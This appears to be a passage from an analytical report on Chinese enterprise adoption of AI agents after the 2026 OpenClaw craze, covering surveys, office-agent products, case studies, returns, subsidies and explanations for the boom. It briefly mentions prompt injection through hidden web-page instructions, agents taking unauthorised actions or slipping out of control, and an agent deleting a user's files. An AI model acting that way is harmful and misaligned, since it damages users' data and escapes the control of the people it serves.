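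The Chinese sample is probably small. KPMG's *Asia Pacific companies are balancing AI ambition with ROI realities* (2026), published in July, reports 521 respondents from six markets and counts Hong Kong and Taiwan as part of China. If the respondents were split evenly among the markets, about 87 would be from China, and the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 8 percentage points. China's 12-point lead over the rest of the world may therefore be real, but its size is uncertain. Agents used in the IT department also may not affect anyone else's work. Worldwide, only 34 percent of the organisations reported significant use of agents by their employees, about half the share that had deployed them in IT.

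A survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin and Peking University's National School of Development found that 59.7 percent of firms had used "digital employees" to some degree. The term loosely describes software that does a job a person might do. Only 13.4 percent of firms had added digital employees to their formal headcount and set performance measures for them, Xinhua reported.

| Organisation | Firms covered | What it counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
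|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaqiu | Chinese enterprises | Use of agents | 17.3% (end of 2024) | 40.3% (first half of 2026) |
| IDC | Chinese industrial enterprises | Deployment of large models and agents | 9.6% (2024) | 47.5% (2025) |
| KPMG | Mostly large firms in China | Agents deployed in technology or IT | – | 81% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Zhaopin and Peking University | Chinese enterprises | Any use of digital employees | – | 59.7% (2026) |
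| Zhaopin and Peking University | Chinese enterprises | Digital employees in the formal headcount | – | 13.4% (2026) |

The results range from 13 to 81 percent mainly because the organisations counted different things. Zhaopin and its partners also found that 97.5 percent of professionals used AI tools at least once a week, but they included chatbots, so that figure doesn't measure the use of agents. It is also far above CNNIC's estimate for the whole population, as expected from a survey of professionals run by a recruitment site.

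Dou, in *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*, wrote in March that IDC also expected Chinese enterprises to have more than 350 million active agents by 2031, after five years of growth at over 135 percent a year. Working backwards gives a starting point of about 5 million agents (350 million ÷ 2.35⁵). These counts don't show what share of firms use agents, because one company may run thousands.

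Xu Qi, the chairman of a supply-chain company, thought most use was still shallow. Xu said in 财联社's *企业级AI Agent进入深水区* (2026) that many firms had only bought accounts for AI models and tried simple question-and-answer tools. Xu's company had developed its own agent software, so the comparison made it look good, but the Zhaopin figures are consistent with Xu's view. Firms that had gone less far outnumbered those that had made a digital employee part of their formal staff by more than three to one.

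### From OpenClaw to workplace products

In the spring, OpenClaw attracted businesses because it saved them a lot of engineering. Previously, a firm that wanted an agent had to write the software that connects a model to its tools, manages access keys and handles errors. OpenClaw supplied this in one package, as China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains.

Chinese technology companies soon began selling agents for offices, including Tencent's WorkBuddy, ByteDance's Doubao Work, Alibaba's QwenWork and Moonshot's Kimi Work. WorkBuddy's desktop program had 20.97 million visits in June 2026, the most of any Chinese office agent, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. That was about 35 percent of the 60.6 million visits to all the platforms measured. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance together had 93 percent of the visits.

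A million people could account for all of WorkBuddy's visits in June if each opened it every working day, or about 21 times. If some people used it less often, the number of users would be higher. QuestMobile counted 18 million monthly users of AI programs on computers, but these included people who did not use agents, so office agents probably had several million users at most, far fewer than chatbots.

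A managed product solves problems that matter to a company but hardly matter to an individual user. If a company let each of its 200 employees install OpenClaw, it would have 200 copies to update, each with its own access keys and plug-ins. If an agent changed a customer's record using an employee's login, the IT department might not be able to tell whether the employee or the agent had done it.

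With a managed product, the company can create the accounts centrally, decide which files each agent may open, limit spending on tokens and log what the agents do. Baidu's office agent, for example, can connect to a company's internal data and business systems but acts only within its permissions, 何 wrote. A June report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the security company 360 lists private deployment among the main advantages of agents made for firms. Private deployment means running the software on servers the firm controls, so confidential files don't have to leave them.

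Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of Tencent Cloud, said in July that firms' demand for agents had "at least doubled" in 2026 but that integrating them with existing systems remained a challenge (Caixin, *As AI Agents Take Off, Integration Becomes an Obstacle*, 2026). AI systems can also need a lot of preparation. Taikang Life Insurance had to organise the rules for more than 1,000 products and the reasoning from 50,000 past cases before its system could advise on insurance applications (Zhang, *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, 2026).

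Small firms rarely have staff who can do this. An executive surnamed Zhou at the cloud company Si-Tech said their main barriers were data security, unpredictable token bills and steep learning curves, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New initiative helps SMEs better leverage AI agents* (2026). An executive at the AI company SenseTime suggested that industry associations put together ready-made packages so that each small firm would not have to learn by trial and error.

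Managed products also have risks. The supplier can close them, as Tencent decided to do with QClaw, and hidden instructions in a web page can still mislead the agent. IDC warned that AI applications were becoming a new way for attackers to get into companies' systems.

### A cattle diagnosis tool, a dumpling shop and a warehouse

Wang Guoyin, an employee at the dairy company Mengniu, used WorkBuddy to build an agent that helps diagnose sick cattle. Wang had no programming background but drew on experience working with farms and on veterinary literature. If a farm worker reports that a cow is eating less, has a temperature of 39.5°C and is giving less milk, the agent asks further questions before suggesting a diagnosis, because those symptoms fit many illnesses.

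Mengniu said the time needed to assess a case at a farm had fallen from about 1.5 days to two hours, a cut of 94 percent if it meant calendar days. But much of the original time may have been spent waiting for a vet, in which case the tool reduced the waiting time more than the time spent on the assessment itself. The Express Tribune attributed the figure to the company and mentioned no outside check.

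The time saved also doesn't show whether the diagnoses were right, and a quick wrong answer could delay treatment. Mengniu could check by asking vets to examine the same animals without seeing the tool's suggestions, then comparing their diagnoses with the tool's. The published account doesn't mention such a test or how many farms use the tool.

As described, the tool is more like a specialised chatbot than an agent that carries out a task, because it asks questions and gives advice while people do the rest. The case best shows how easy such tools have become to make, since someone who understood cattle could build one without waiting for a programmer. However, Mengniu and Tencent both had reasons to publicise a success.

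In April, Li Bo, the owner of the Jinguyuan dumpling shop in Beijing, wrote a skill, or agent plug-in, for customers and put it on GitHub. Customers who add it can ask their agents to check the menu, recommend dishes or join the queue.

Without a skill, an agent has to work out how to use a shop's app or website, often by looking at one screen after another. That can be slow, as Baidu's coffee order in March showed. A skill's written instructions can let the agent skip some of those steps, but they help only customers who already have an agent.

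This account of the shop comes from ClawBeat's *A dumpling shop becomes a poster child of AI adoption in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in the magazine Rest of World. The summary gives no figures for orders, waiting times or sales, so readers can't check whether the shop gained anything. Li trained in telecommunications engineering, which is not typical of restaurant owners. The shop offered customers coupons for tokens through a partnership with a cloud provider, so the skill may have been useful mostly as publicity.

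An electronics manufacturer in Suzhou used agents in a more central part of its business. Its stock levels and shipments changed constantly, and it had relied on experienced workers to plan them in Excel. Baidu built an agent that forecast what the warehouse would need and used a second Baidu system to find better loading plans. After more than 200 rounds of improvement, the loading fulfilment rate rose from under 60 percent to over 80 percent, and daily shipping speed rose by 30 percent.

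These may be two measures of one improvement, because going from 60 to 80 percent is an increase of a third. 何 took the results from a project that Baidu was promoting at its own conference. 何 did not name the manufacturer, explain how it calculated the loading rate or mention an independent check. Orders may also have become easier to plan for during those months. A stronger test would have compared a warehouse using the agent with a similar one using the old method over the same period.

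The same article describes a use similar to the one Sun Lei had in mind when she queued in Beijing. A recruitment services company used Baidu's agent to screen more than 1,000 résumés a day, with accuracy above 80 percent. At 80 percent, the agent would misjudge 200 of every 1,000 résumés. Recruiters would notice unsuitable candidates who got through, but they might never see the good ones the agent rejected.

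### Use and financial return

The most widely quoted evidence on returns comes from a different KPMG survey, *Global tech report 2026* (2026), in which 24 percent of organisations said they had deployed AI at scale and were getting a return on investment across several uses. KPMG's *Tech executives double down on AI talent and adaptive strategies* (2026) adds that 88 percent "are investing in building agentic AI into their systems".

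Chinese coverage made the 88 percent sound like a measure of use, but a firm can invest in building agents for a year before anyone uses them. The Xinhua story that mentioned Mengniu said the organisations "were incorporating" agents, while the 证券时报 headline *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* said they already had.

The KPMG survey covered 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries, 29 percent of them in the Asia-Pacific region, at organisations with annual revenue above $100 million. KPMG's Chinese branch promotes the report with the same global figures and no breakdown for China. KPMG did the research in 2025, before the OpenClaw craze in China.

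The 24 percent covers every kind of AI, so it does not show how many firms with agents make money from them. These respondents chose the top level, a return at scale, when asked how far their organisation had got with AI. Another 50 percent chose the next level down, at which some AI uses already return business value. In the previous survey, 31 percent chose the top level and 43 percent the next. The share reporting at least some value was therefore 74 percent in both surveys, but fewer firms reported a return at scale in the later one.

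KPMG's quarterly survey shows how much question wording matters. In *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76 percent of 2,145 leaders agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value, but only 7 percent placed their organisation in the "established ROI" stage. Respondents had to pick one of six stages, so a firm that was earning a return on one use while spreading AI to other departments could reasonably have chosen an earlier stage. The share of firms with any return is therefore probably higher than 7 percent.

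In the same survey, 49 percent of organisations had delayed or scaled back agents when costs began to outweigh benefits. PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026) adds that some of these firms had paused their rollouts. A company with ten projects would count if it had postponed one, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all agent projects failed.

The most useful figures for China come from the consultancy Accenture, which studied 160 Chinese enterprises in eight industries. Only 14 percent were getting what it called scaled value from AI, up from 9 percent a year earlier. To qualify, a firm needed a rise of more than 10 percent in production efficiency or more than 5 percent in revenue or profit. According to Zhang, 88 percent of firms that had run AI pilots the year before had moved beyond them, a figure unrelated to KPMG's 88 percent.

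Accenture's threshold is high enough to exclude a firm that raised its efficiency by 8 percent. The sample is also small, and the 14 percent that met the threshold amount to about 22 of 160 firms. If Accenture had drawn random samples of 160 firms in both years, a difference of at least five points would arise by chance about one time in six, even if nothing had changed. The results are therefore stronger evidence that few firms met the threshold than that the share rose.

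The report put much of the blame on the cost of tokens. Accenture found that the same task could take up to 17 times as many tokens depending on how the AI system divided the work, which tools it called and which model it used. Cao Qifeng, who leads Accenture's data and AI business in China, said companies' annual budgets had risen by tens of millions of yuan without visible returns.

Some companies had made this worse by rewarding use for its own sake. Accenture's Qiu Jing criticised ranking employees by the number of tokens they consumed. An employee can climb such a ranking by giving an agent pointless work. Qiu said firms had begun to choose cheaper or more capable models depending on the task instead.

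Cao compared the situation to when factories replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little at first because they changed nothing else. If that comparison is right, low returns in 2026 could be a normal early stage. But Accenture, as a consultancy, earns money by helping firms reorganise, so it has an interest in this explanation. Returns may also be low because some uses of agents are not worth their cost.

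The gains also seem to be very uneven. PwC (2026), another large consultancy, surveyed 1,217 companies worldwide and found that 20 percent of them had captured 74 percent of the economic gains from AI. On average, a company in that group gained about 11 times as much as one outside it. PwC rates Chinese enterprises as catching up with the leaders, which is compatible with Accenture's finding that most of them had yet to see a large benefit.

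### Reliability, security and jobs

Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a government institute, says agents are still not reliable enough for long tasks. Firms therefore hesitate to use them in core operations, which Zhong sees as a reason returns are not yet widespread. The cases above fit this explanation, since people can reject the advice from Mengniu's tool and a recruiter can review the agent's shortlist. An agent that paid suppliers by itself would need a much lower error rate.

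Better models have not completely solved the problem. Sun Xin wrote in a management magazine article, which Huxiu republished in August, that leading models now scored above 80 percent on the main software engineering tests and could keep track of work lasting hours or even days. But their behaviour was still unstable, and the kinds of mistakes they made changed when developers updated them, so a company might have to retest even a thoroughly tested agent after an update.

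Sun also found that companies often failed to specify in advance which decisions an agent could make alone, so employees lost trust in the agent when something went wrong. The article recommends starting with frequent tasks that have clear rules and measurable results. Résumé screening is a frequent task, but its results are harder to measure than those of loading trucks.

Zhong names security as the other main obstacle, citing data leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents. Individual users faced the same dangers in the spring, but a company's agent may have access to thousands of customers' records instead of one person's files.

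The effect on jobs is much less clear. Lyu Weifeng, of the China Software Industry Association, expects agents to put pressure on routine jobs while employers struggle to find people with several kinds of skill. In October, the government issued guidelines calling for measures to limit job losses.

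## Explanations for the speed of adoption

Commentators have attributed the craze to government policy, commercial promotion, worry about work and public optimism about AI. All four were present in China in March 2026, so their effects are hard to separate, but the timing of the craze helps. Interest in OpenClaw surged within a few weeks and had faded by the end of the summer. A condition that stayed the same throughout could explain why many people were receptive, but not why interest surged in March or faded soon afterwards.

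### The AI Plus targets

The Chinese government was promoting agents before OpenClaw existed. In August 2025 it launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets targets for the "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices (智能终端) and intelligent agents (智能体)" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030.

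The translation is a little narrower than the Chinese text, where the target covers 智能终端、智能体等应用, or "applications such as smart terminals and agents". A smart terminal is a device with built-in AI, such as a phone, so someone who talks to a phone's assistant might count toward the target without ever having used an agent.

The State Council, China's cabinet, did not specify what the 70 percent is a share of, and accounts differ. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* describes it as the share of the population using AI. The Wire China reported it as the share of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing that have agents in their workflows. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, describes it as the adoption of AI applications in six priority areas, but in the original document those areas belong to a separate goal. The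 United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, found no guidance on how the government would measure penetration, and this reading fits the text best.

China's distance from the target in 2026 depends almost entirely on this choice.

| What the target might count | Closest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| People who have OpenClaw | about 1% of the public (Fu Sheng's guess in March) |
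| Enterprises that use agents | 40.3% (Shaqiu, first half of the year) |
| People who use any generative AI | over 50% of the population (CNNIC, June) |
| People who use a phone maker's AI app | 54% of the population, or 67% of internet users (calculated from QuestMobile's June figure) |

A vague target can still change behaviour, because officials have to show progress towards it. Chongqing's municipal government (2025) copied the category and set an earlier deadline, aiming for over 70 percent by 2026 and over 80 percent by 2027. But a city could largely meet these targets through sales of new phones, so they put less pressure on anyone to adopt agents than one might expect from the percentages.

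The central government repeated its support in early March 2026, just as the craze was starting. In its *Report on the Work of the Government*, which sets out its plans for the year, it promised to "promote faster application of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents". This was one sentence in a very long document. It signalled to companies and local officials that agents were safe to support, but it is unlikely to be why many retirees queued outside Tencent.

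### Subsidies on paper and money paid

On Saturday 7 March, the day after Tencent's installation event in Shenzhen, the city's Longgang district published its plan to subsidise OpenClaw. The Wuxi High-Tech Zone in Jiangsu province followed on Monday. At least seven local governments announced programmes within days, according to The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*. The subsidies were therefore a response to the craze, although they may have added to it.

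The Decoder took the speed of these announcements as a sign that Beijing saw agents as a source of economic growth. However, China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* says that the central government had no unified policy on OpenClaw at that point and seemed to be tolerating local experiments while it worried about cybersecurity. Local governments had their own reason to hurry, as CFR points out, because they were competing to show support for priority technologies.

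News reports often valued Longgang's offer at up to 10 million yuan. The district government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, set that amount as the limit for an equity investment, in which public funds would buy a stake in a young company. The largest grants were 4 million yuan. Most of the measures were for businesses and developers.

| What Longgang proposed to support | Terms in the draft |
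|---|---|
| Free installation of OpenClaw in "lobster service areas" | A subsidy, of unstated size, for the organisations that run them |
| Contributions of code, skills and applications for robots | Up to 2 million yuan |
| A firm's purchase or development of an OpenClaw system | Up to 40% of the cost, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year |
| "Lobster boxes", storage devices that are ready to use | 30% of the market price |
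| New one-person companies | Up to two months' free housing and 18 months' discounted office space |
| Early-stage one-person companies with strong technology | Equity investment of up to 10 million yuan |

The district's draft left the starting date blank and invited comments until 6 April, according to *Shenzhen district backs OpenClaw boom despite growing security concerns* (Baptista, 2026). By then, many of the people who had tried OpenClaw in March were already losing interest. Wuxi's 12 policies were also a draft, offering up to 5 million yuan for projects such as robots and automated inspection, according to *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026). They would also require anyone deploying OpenClaw to have a certificate showing that it had been adapted for domestic use, according to *Chinese high-tech zone rolls out OpenClaw support policies*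 (Global Times).

There is no known adopted version of either draft, and no known record of payments under them. Other places announced funds with fixed totals, which give a better idea of scale. According to the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026), an AI district in Changzhou set up a fund of 100 million yuan with a limit of 10 million per project, so it could fund as few as ten projects.

Longgang made one concrete offer in June, a free seven-day course for 40 people, with meals and lodging. 罗 (2026), in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名*, reported that each student would get a 1,000 yuan voucher for making hardware prototypes, and another 5,000 yuan in vouchers for starting a business in the district. If all 40 started one, the vouchers would total 240,000 yuan. The students were to build agents on Coze, a ByteDance platform. The course excluded people over 45, so it would have turned away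 many of the pensioners who came to the installation events in March.

Government support for agents increased over the following months. In early May, three central agencies issued guidelines on deploying agents, with 19 suggested uses, according to CFR. On 18 June, seven ministries called for more one-person AI companies, and Suzhou and Beijing published their own plans, according to 证券日报's *增量政策力挺人工智能一人公司* (2026). In July, several Beijing districts offered to pay part of these companies' bills for AI models and computing power, according to 新京报's *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026). Dongcheng district proposed to cover half, up to a million yuan, in a draft open for comment until 28 July.

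A company would have to spend 2 million yuan to get the full amount from Dongcheng. Someone running an agent on a rented server for 280 yuan a month would get 1,680 yuan a year, and a user spending 3,200 yuan a month would get 19,200. Most one-person companies would therefore likely get a small fraction of the full amount.

Officials also discouraged the use of OpenClaw by issuing security warnings and banning it at government agencies and state-owned companies. Several schools banned it too. Officials wanted agents in general to spread but had serious doubts about OpenClaw. Their support probably helped the Chinese workplace products that came later more than it helped OpenClaw.

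In one good example of policy reaching users directly, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission ran an OpenClaw training session as part of its AI Plus work. Baptista reported that the session took place in the week of the Tencent event and that thousands of people attended. The audience was larger than at any of the companies' installation events, although attendees may only have watched a demonstration.

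### What companies stood to gain

When an agent runs all day on a rented server, both the cloud company and the model company earn money, so free installation is a way to attract paying customers.

The immediate income was small for companies of this size. If each of the 100,000 OpenClaw users on Tencent's cloud had paid 99 yuan a year for a server, the lowest price CNA found, Tencent would have received about 10 million yuan. At 50 to 200 yuan a month, it would have received 60 to 240 million yuan a year. Token sales would have added to this, but many users gave up OpenClaw within weeks.

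A more convincing motive is control over how people reach other services. Li Tian told 中国证券报 that companies were competing for the new entry point to AI applications, and that whoever controlled an agent's tasks, tools and permissions would be closer to owning the next big platform. Someone who wants coffee now opens a particular app and chooses a shop, but with an agent they might just ask for a coffee and let the software choose both. The company that runs the agent could then influence which shops get orders, much as a search engine influences which websites people visit.

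This would threaten any company whose business depends on people opening its app, which helps explain why so many released an agent at once. ByteDance connected its version, ArkClaw, to its workplace app Feishu, and Tencent connected agents to WeChat. Even if neither company expected much profit from OpenClaw, each had a reason to compete so that the other wouldn't have the market to itself.

Investors gave companies another reason to move quickly, because a company could benefit from announcing a lobster product before anyone had used it. Global Times reported that on 9 March, Chinese shares in cloud computing and AI applications rose sharply, and UCloud, a cloud provider, rose by the 20 percent daily limit.

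### What WeChat changed

A super-app removes several steps for a beginner. WeChat users already have an account, know how to send a message and have often set up payments. When Tencent added an agent to WeChat, users could give it instructions in the same app they used to message their families. CFR contrasts this with iMessage, Instagram and WhatsApp, where skilled users could connect OpenClaw but nobody offered a one-click version.

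CFR argues that agents need access to messaging, payments, social media and shopping, and that Tencent and Alibaba can supply all of these themselves. This advantage was still partly unrealized, because Tencent's Clawbot mainly managed email, calendars and files. Being able to message an agent in WeChat does not mean that the agent can spend the money in a WeChat account, and many users would not want it to.

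Chinese companies also compete with one another, so an agent in Tencent's WeChat can't easily shop on Alibaba's sites unless Alibaba gives it access. The industry ministry ran a campaign in 2021 to make the two companies open their services to each other, and CFR suggests regulators might eventually do the same for agents. Until then, an agent from one company may work well only with that company's services.

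Commercial promotion fits the timing of the craze much better than policy does. According to Global Voices, big Chinese cloud companies rushed to release their own versions after Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February and moved OpenClaw to an independent foundation. The crowds came about three weeks later. But the rush for vouchers among Tencent's own employees showed that companies were responding to interest as well as creating it.

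Tencent's decision to close QClaw, an agent that took instructions through WeChat, suggests that offering an agent through an app with hundreds of millions of users does not ensure that people will find a regular use for it.

In April, China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, attributed the boom more to cheap AI models, competition between cloud companies and government support than to culture. It expected the boom to be more than a passing trend. This economic explanation is stronger for firms than for individuals. Chinese models were cheaper than American ones, but individuals were more likely to compare an agent's monthly bill with a free chatbot.

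### Worry about work

Youth unemployment in China was above 16 percent, so many young people had reason to learn new skills or look for another source of income. Local governments promoted agents as an answer to this problem. Their subsidies often went to "one-person companies", known in China by the English initials OPC. The founder of such a company uses AI for work that would otherwise need employees, such as programming, marketing and customer service.

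Zhao Yikang, the student who had AI build a website for his planned photo business, resembles the founders these policies were meant for. But the reported numbers of such companies are small. 新京报 reported that four received licences in Beijing's economic development zone in April under a simplified procedure. The city planned to support more than 500 that year, which would make little difference to unemployment even if they all survived.

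One-person companies cope badly with setbacks, as 证券日报 pointed out, and many offer the same thing as their competitors. They also often lack collateral for a bank loan. Beijing planned for banks to consider other evidence, including how many tokens a company had used. This could help a busy start-up with no property, but it could also reward a founder for running an agent that achieves nothing.

Employees also worried about falling behind. The tech blogger Yuan Guoxing wrote that people who installed a lobster feared they couldn't afford it, but "if you don’t, you’re afraid of being left out", in Global Voices' translation. Sun Lei, the human resources manager at the Beijing event, gave a similar reason for coming. Steinberger told Bloomberg that in many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don’t use OpenClaw", according to CFR. That cannot have been true at the state-owned companies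 that banned the software.

Some of the people who encouraged this worry also sold agents. At a business summit in Beijing in March, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, predicted that agents would disrupt or even replace much white-collar work, The Wire China reported. Influencers urged their followers to start using agents before it was too late. State-funded media tried to cool the craze, which suggests that officials also thought the fear was widespread.

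Worry about jobs can't explain the craze by itself. According to CFR, Americans are also anxious about losing work to AI, but their anxiety comes with distrust of the technology. People who expect AI to take their jobs may rush to learn it, avoid it or want the government to restrict it. Companies offering free help and officials offering subsidies gave Chinese users more encouragement to learn it.

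Youth unemployment had also been high for years, so it does not explain the timing. The fear of being left out might, because it depends on what other people seem to be doing. Videos of long queues would have made people without OpenClaw feel late, while reports of deleted files and of users paying to have it removed would have reassured them about waiting. This fear could therefore have grown and shrunk with the craze even if job prospects stayed the same.

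### Public optimism about AI

People in China tend to be more positive about AI than people in the United States. The Wire China, citing surveys in Stanford University's AI Index, reported that Chinese consumers were generally more optimistic than people elsewhere, more eager to try new technology, and less concerned about safety. Notebookcheck's *OpenClaw in China* cites a 2025 survey in which almost 70 percent of Chinese workers thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with about 33 percent of Americans.

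Notebookcheck does not name the survey or give its sample size or wording. It also compares Chinese workers with Americans in general. If the American figure includes retired people, who may be more sceptical, some of the gap would come from age and employment rather than nationality.

International surveys are usually conducted online, and their Chinese samples tend to include too many city residents and graduates. About a fifth of China's population was not online in December 2025. But this bias probably does not explain the whole gap. If the survey represented only 60 percent of Chinese workers, and 70 percent of those workers saw more benefits than risks, the national figure would be 42 percent even if no other workers agreed. That would still be higher than the American figure.

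That calculation assumes people answered honestly. Some respondents in China may not want to criticise a technology that the government promotes, even in an anonymous survey. Others may agree with a positive statement out of politeness. The size of these effects is unknown, so the survey is better evidence that a gap exists than that the gap is 37 points.

Approving of AI in general is also different from being willing to let it act alone. In a YouGov poll cited by CFR, 68 percent of Americans said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf. CFR gives no comparable figure for China, but someone there could think that AI will improve medicine and still refuse to give an agent access to their email. Luo, the Shanghai consultant, came to a similar view about giving an agent access to his work computer after QClaw deleted his files.

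Opinion online in China was more mixed than the pictures of the crowds suggested. Fan Deng, a popular user of the social media site Weibo, advised people, "Instead of raising a lobster, take care of yourself first." Capelouto reported that by September, some analysts thought observers had overstated the Chinese public's excitement about AI. Much of the evidence for that excitement had come from the OpenClaw craze, including stories of grandmothers installing the software.

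Citing a Bloomberg article from August, Capelouto also gave the other view, that optimism about AI remained higher in China, partly because for many people there "technology has repeatedly broadened opportunity". The two views are compatible, because people who had seen smartphones and mobile payments improve their lives had equally good reason to try a new technology and to drop it if it didn't help them.

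Optimism about AI does not reliably predict which country used OpenClaw more. The United States had the most visible instances at the end of January and again had more than China by September, although Americans were much more sceptical throughout. A small number of enthusiasts can account for all the instances in a scan, whatever the rest of the population thinks. The ranking is uncertain because internet scans miss many agents.

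### Why interest rose and then fell

Official support was growing while interest in OpenClaw fell, and Chinese optimism about AI seems to have lasted, so neither can explain the fall. Official support may have made the earlier rise larger by reassuring companies that agents were welcome, and optimism may have done so by making people more willing to queue for an afternoon.

Marketing did change. In March, several of China's largest companies were promoting OpenClaw at the same time, offering free help from engineers, vouchers and toys. Tencent's 17-city tour was due to last 40 days and finish around the end of April. Companies then put more effort into their own agents, which gave them more control and did not require customers to learn about OpenClaw.

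The novelty also wore off, and users learned what an agent cost to run. Free installation hid the difficulty and expense at first, but people who started in early March had seen a month of bills by early April. Global Voices reported that many users lost their enthusiasm in less than a month because running an agent took too much time, skill and money. This fits the prices Yuan listed and explains why even people optimistic about AI might give up.

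Steep falls in Google searches and GitHub visits in April showed that OpenClaw also lost attention outside China. That decline probably had little to do with Chinese unemployment or subsidies. The simplest explanation is that people everywhere were curious about a new kind of software and many found it too much trouble. China was unusual in how many companies helped beginners try it at once.

Policy better explains why the use of agents kept growing in firms. Software subsidies and adoption targets are aimed at organisations, and managers can act on them whether or not OpenClaw is in fashion. But policy can account for only part of this growth. In KPMG's third-quarter survey, 69 percent of firms worldwide had deployed agents in their technology departments, most of them in countries without anything like AI Plus.
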